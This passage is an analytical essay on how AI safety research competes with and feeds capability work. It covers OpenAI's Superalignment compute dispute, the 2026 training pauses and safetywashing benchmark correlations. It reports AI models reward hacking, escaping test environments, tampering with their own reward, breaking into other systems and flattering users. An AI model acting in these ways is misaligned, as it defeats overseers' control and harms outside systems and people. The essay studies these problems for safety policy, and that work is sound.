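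The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. By Amodei's reasoning, a year gained now is worth more than a year gained in 2023 because researchers have better models to study. If that remains true, a year gained shortly before the most dangerous systems appear would be worth still more, but it would also be harder to get, because companies and governments would then have the most to lose by waiting.

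### Putting known methods to use

Amodei's November essay gives a first indication of what a company does with extra time. He reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve safety and security. According to The Straits Times, he said the delay helped the company move staff and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He gave no comparable measure of progress in alignment, which is much harder to count, and it isn't clear from the number how serious the security issues were. But fixing them mostly meant applying what security engineers already know, and Anthropic had lacked the staff and time to do it.

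Kapoor and Narayanan took a similar view of the Hugging Face attack, which they think known methods would have prevented. On this account, the scarcest thing is often a company's willingness to use existing safety methods, and further discoveries will not help until the company uses them. Amodei partly agrees that goodwill is not enough. He proposes in the November essay that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with the same access as employees. Mynavi News reports that he also wants authorities to be able to block a model that doesn't meet a safety standard suited to its capabilities.

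Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but rejects the optimism behind it. He thinks Amodei has to assume that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptably small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he does not expect this to hold for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right, a company willing to adopt every method now available would still not be ready, and lack of knowledge would again be the obstacle.

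Rules of the kind Amodei wants also depend on research. An official can't block a model for failing a standard unless someone has worked out how to measure whether the model meets it, which is the work Thiergart wanted MIRI to do. The experts in the 2025 survey put tests for dangerous abilities near the top of their list, and thought $10 million would bring measurable advances in them within two years. Research on measurement is therefore useful even to people who think the main obstacle is political. The case for researching a new training method is weaker if companies have no reason to adopt it.

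For every serious incident, investigators could check whether an already published method would have prevented it and whether the company had tried to apply that method. If most incidents could have been prevented by published methods that companies hadn't tried, extra money would do more good in enforcement, auditing and security staff than in new research. If the incidents had happened even though companies applied the best available methods, the case for expanding research would be much stronger.

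## How safety research competes with capability work and feeds it

Applying safety methods and finding better ones both take engineers, chips and managers' time, which a company's capability teams also want. But safety research also often produces results that make a system more capable or easier to sell. Through this effect, called capability spillover, money spent on safety can speed up the capability work it was supposed to balance.

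If competition is the main problem, safety teams will tend to lose when managers weigh their requests, which may prevent harm to strangers years later, against requests that should bring in revenue next quarter. Supporters of more safety research then have good reason to ask for a share of staff or computing power that managers can't reassign.

Because safety research can also advance capabilities, a call for "more safety research" is ambiguous. In the earlier example, a field needs twelve years to solve a safety problem but has five before dangerous systems arrive, so it will finish 42 percent of the work in time. A discovery that completes another 3 percent but brings those systems forward by six months leaves the field worse off, because it would have completed about 4 percent in those six months. Someone who fears extinction could therefore want much more of one kind of safety research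 and less of another, but she could not express that preference in the survey.

### A promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to protect a safety budget. On 5 July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to work out how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to do the research at scale. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them.

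After both leaders resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture, according to Goldman (2024).

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious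 ideas.

Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years or 5 units a year. One of Kahn's sources thought it could have meant 1 or 2 units a year for three years and most of the 20 in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team. The announcement also said many teams would contribute to the goal, so the company could have counted other teams' work.

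Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Their account fits what Leike said publicly. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start. Sutskever never returned to work afterward, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips.

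Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models already in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe, and they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research organisation rather than keep them apart. Researchers who work beside the people training a model hear about problems early and can get the training changed, while a separate team is easy to ignore. But Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, and cuts to safety work are hard to notice once it has no budget of its own.

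### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two companies did take resources away from capability work. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began before the company knew about any breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates its start to early April, and Fortune (2026) gives the same month. The earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfers alongside the training pauses that followed the summer's breaches, so readers could easily mistake the transfers for a response to the breaches too.

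Anthropic moved the engineers because its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and staff were running many more autonomous agents inside the company. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. The transfers were temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer, before Anthropic discovered the breaches.

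Little of this was safety research as the survey defines it. The engineers blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters, removed accounts that didn't need access to sensitive systems, and retired old infrastructure. Security specialists already know how to take these precautions. Anthropic let the effort take priority over research where necessary, so it may have delayed some safety research.

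Anthropic's work on its training environments, the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning, is closer to research. The model earns a reward for succeeding at a task, but if the task has a flaw, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a Mythos model after noticing reward hacking. By spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

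After the breaches came to light in July, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. Tests for dangerous abilities are safety research, so the pause interrupted safety work as well as capability work.

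One new piece of research did come out of that summer. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor any of several released models behaved as badly in the same hacking simulations. The experiment supports Anthropic's belief that flawed training contributed to the breaches, though the company says cheating in training was not the only cause.

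OpenAI stopped more of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and reported great cost and delays to frontier research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

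When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it put safety and alignment work first, so for a few weeks safety researchers had the priority that the Superalignment team had wanted. OpenAI also said it was investing aggressively in alignment research, but it gave no figure, and neither company said in its announcement what happened to the chips that the pauses freed.

OpenAI has published an estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models concerned. A company that used 30 percent of its computing power to run monitored models would need about another 6 percent to monitor them. That is a large share, and the monitoring could reduce risk a good deal, but almost none of that computing power would go to research. If a law required frontier developers to devote a fixed share of their computing power to "safety", they could meet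 much of the requirement through monitoring, without adding any researchers.

The events of 2026 mostly moved people and computing power into security, with a smaller amount of new research. Managers made these changes because they saw an immediate threat to the company, such as a stolen model or a break-in at another company. The Superalignment team worked on a less immediate danger, losing control of a system that doesn't exist yet.

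Competition with other companies limits how long any pause can last. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if it couldn't control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some of the pressure comes from inside the company. Mint reports that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned that month and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

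### Billions raised in the name of safety

Competition for people has grown as new laboratories have opened. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product.

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded one of these laboratories, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months and about $8 billion in all, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and, according to Kahn's sources, took part in the decisions on the Superalignment team's chips.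 She later founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion and describes its aim as AI that extends human will and judgement.

It is hard to say how much of Safe Superintelligence's work counts as safety research. Its $8 billion is nearly 29 times the rough estimate of what everyone outside the frontier developers spends on safety research in a year. Even a tenth of that money would be almost three times the annual estimate. But the company's goal is to build something more capable than any present system. The survey defines safety research by its main purpose, and a company that treats safety and capability as one project may not be able to say which purpose is the main one.

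Its effect on other employers is easier to work out. At the $200,000 a year the earlier estimates assumed for a safety researcher, $8 billion would pay for 40,000 years of work. A laboratory with that much money probably spends most of it on chips, but it can still outbid any university or nonprofit for the few people it wants. When an alignment researcher moves there from a nonprofit, the number of people who call their work safety research stays the same, but the researcher may spend a larger share of their time building a more powerful system.

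### Training on people's ratings

The standard example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used on simulated robots in 2017. They developed it partly to give machines goals that nobody can write down exactly, and it became central to commercial chatbots.

For a chatbot, the method begins with people who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answer A has the score *r*ₐ and answer B has *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

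1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, the chatbot could learn to give strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The method's commercial value was obvious early on. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of one such model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training.

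*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments over whether work of this kind belongs to safety. Defenders of the work say that alignment concerns only how well people can direct a system towards a goal, not what the system can do, and that a very capable system is dangerous if it misreads its instructions. Critics answer that people prefer smarter answers, so training a model on their preferences makes it generally smarter. They also complain that these preferences are mostly about code, summaries and edited text, which makes the work "business alignment", and that people sometimes prefer things that are bad for them or for others.

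Michael Nielsen has complained that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and training with human feedback fits that complaint well. Its benefit for the most dangerous systems is also uncertain. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it said that current alignment techniques such as human feedback would fail with systems much smarter than people, because people could no longer judge the answers. If OpenAI is right, the method has so far made chatbots polite and profitable but has not solved the problem its inventors meant it to solve.

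Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment training with a drop in harmful and biased output, which is a safety gain by most definitions. Training on people's ratings of answers is a large part of alignment training. Companies would probably have arrived at this method anyway, because asking customers which answer they like is a fairly obvious idea. The method also gave researchers models that follow instructions, which they now use as subjects and assistants in safety experiments.

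Nobody can directly test how much the method sped up AI development, but one of Ren and colleagues' results offers some evidence. They tested chat models, which had been trained with human feedback, and base models, which had not. On a test of conversation designed to match human preferences, some of the best base models beat many of the chat models. Size can therefore make up for some of the missing training. Without human feedback, useful chatbots might have come a little later and from larger models, in which case the method did less harm and less good than the two sides suppose.

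### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace such arguments with measurement, so they asked whether models do better on well-known safety tests simply because they are more capable. If so, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which the team calls safetywashing.

They gave 27 base models and 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. For each group, they calculated a capability score using the weighted combination of the twelve results that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.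 A correlation of 100 percent means identical rankings, zero means no relation, and minus 100 percent means opposite rankings.

TruthfulQA is a good example. It consists of 817 questions designed to tempt a model into repeating common misconceptions, and researchers often use it to study honesty. Its correlation with capability was 81.2 percent among chat models. To see how close that is, take five models, number them from most to least capable, and suppose that their order on TruthfulQA is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of them are one place out of position and one is where it should be. The formula for a rank correlation uses the squares of these differences, *d*, and the number of models, *n*:

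1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

That is almost the correlation for TruthfulQA, which is 81.2 percent. In eight of the ten possible pairs, the more capable model also ranks as more truthful. With 26 models, a correlation of 81.2 percent means that a model's capability and truthfulness ranks typically differ by between four and five places, compared with between ten and eleven if the rankings were unrelated.

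For comparison, American students' mathematics results on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. MMLU, a general knowledge test and one of the twelve tests used to build the capability score, has a correlation of 83.2 percent with that score. TruthfulQA was not one of the twelve, but its correlation with the score is almost as high. A buyer who already knows how capable a chat model is therefore learns little more from its TruthfulQA result.

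The table gives results for chat models. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40 percent as low.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
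| Matching human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Even treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Resisting prompts that another model wrote to defeat safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
| Acting ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
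| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests closely follow capability. The tests on which more capable models did worse are more worrying, because those models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A company that relied on progress in capabilities to make its models safe would have improved its scores on many tests while making these two problems worse.

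Small differences in how a test works can greatly change the result. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while another, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had 20.1 percent. A model that is 60 percent sure of every answer and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time. But the Brier score also includes accuracy, so it gives the first model a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Anyone who compared the two by Brier score would wrongly think the more accurate model was better calibrated.

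Two parts of the same test can also correlate with general capability in opposite directions. In a well-known test of social bias, the correlation was −37.3 percent for the ambiguous questions and 76.8 percent for the questions with a clear answer, which the test's designers had included only as a point of comparison. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the clear questions as evidence of safety.

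The figures are less precise than they look. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, the true correlation for TruthfulQA could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent, and a measured correlation of 40 percent could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70. Eight of the models were versions of Qwen1.5, which makes the estimates even less precise. The very high and very low results can still be reliably placed above or below the 40 percent line, but those near the line could easily belong on the other side.

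Ren and colleagues also take a side in the dispute. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, and they conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined future dangers to research problems, is counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research. In their favour, they reported results that count against their own project leader's work, since Dan Hendrycks had helped create two of the tests whose scores turned out to follow capability most closely.

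Their results show that better capabilities can raise safety scores. Spillover is the reverse: safety research raises capabilities. A correlation between models can't prove that this happens. A researcher who makes one model more truthful without improving anything else has made real progress, even if truthfulness and capability are closely correlated across other models. Ren and colleagues accept this but think people ignore such distinctions once a test becomes popular. They also point out that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. That incentive will grow if donors give the field over $1 billion a year.

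The resulting advice for funders is to spend less on problems that better models will probably solve by themselves and more on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. Yann LeCun expects something similar of ordinary engineering, but this advice treats each problem separately. His expectation would roughly hold for misconceptions but not for weapons.

### Newer models

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none comes close to the best systems of 2026. Companies' own figures give a partial update. In Path to Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead.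 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

In the 2024 study, more capable models were if anything slightly worse at resisting such tricks, whereas here the more capable model is much better. But OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions, so the improvement shows that targeted safety work can succeed, not that greater capability is enough by itself. The numbers also come from the company selling the model and measure a kind of failure it already knew about. They cover only two models, so they can't replace a new study of many.

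OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Alignment has become a selling point, at least where customers can see it.

Companies are also likely to prefer safety methods that don't reduce capability. In its August experiment with AI agents as alignment researchers, Anthropic excluded every method that lowered the general ability of the models being repaired. That rule is reasonable if the aim is to find a method that developers will adopt. But it would also rule out a method that made a model much safer and slightly less able, which might be what people need for a dangerous enough system.

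### Whether each needs the other

Many people at frontier developers think safety and capability research are complements rather than rivals, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. They argue that researchers need capable models to study the dangers of capable models, and that a company can't safely use a powerful model until it knows how to control it. OpenAI made the first point when it announced a $7.5 million grant to outside alignment researchers. It said that frontier laboratories are uniquely positioned to do research that needs the best models and a lot of computing power.

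Several cases support the view that safety research and capability work depend on each other. Anthropic needed both a strong model and its flawed training environments to learn what those environments do to such a model. The Superalignment team's plan depended on an AI system that could do alignment research, and AI agents can now do at least some of that research. Safety work has also become a condition for capability work, since OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had met new safety and security requirements. Better monitoring in July would have saved the company weeks of delay.

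More capable models give safety researchers more to study, but they can also make safety work harder. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as the breaches revealed, and that reward hacking gets harder to monitor and prevent as models advance. If each new generation of models adds to the difficulty faster than it helps researchers, they will fall behind even as they learn more.

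The argument is a good reason to give safety researchers full use of the best existing model. It doesn't justify building the next one sooner, though its supporters sometimes want it to. Current models already cheat, deceive and break into other companies' systems, and nobody has finished studying why.

Two activities can be complements and still compete for resources. A restaurant needs both cooks and waiters, but money spent on a cook can't also hire a waiter. The Superalignment team worked inside one of the world's leading AI companies, with some of the best models available, and still couldn't get enough chips. In Gan's model, a developer gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety. If the value of the two together were their product, a basic way to describe complements, it would be 50 × 5 = 250. Moving one percentage point from capability to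 safety would raise it to 49 × 6 = 294, a gain of 18 percent, and further transfers would keep adding value until the shares were equal. Real research doesn't follow such a simple formula, but when one of two complements is much scarcer, an extra unit of it is usually worth more. People who believe that safety and capability need each other therefore have a reason to want safety's share to grow.
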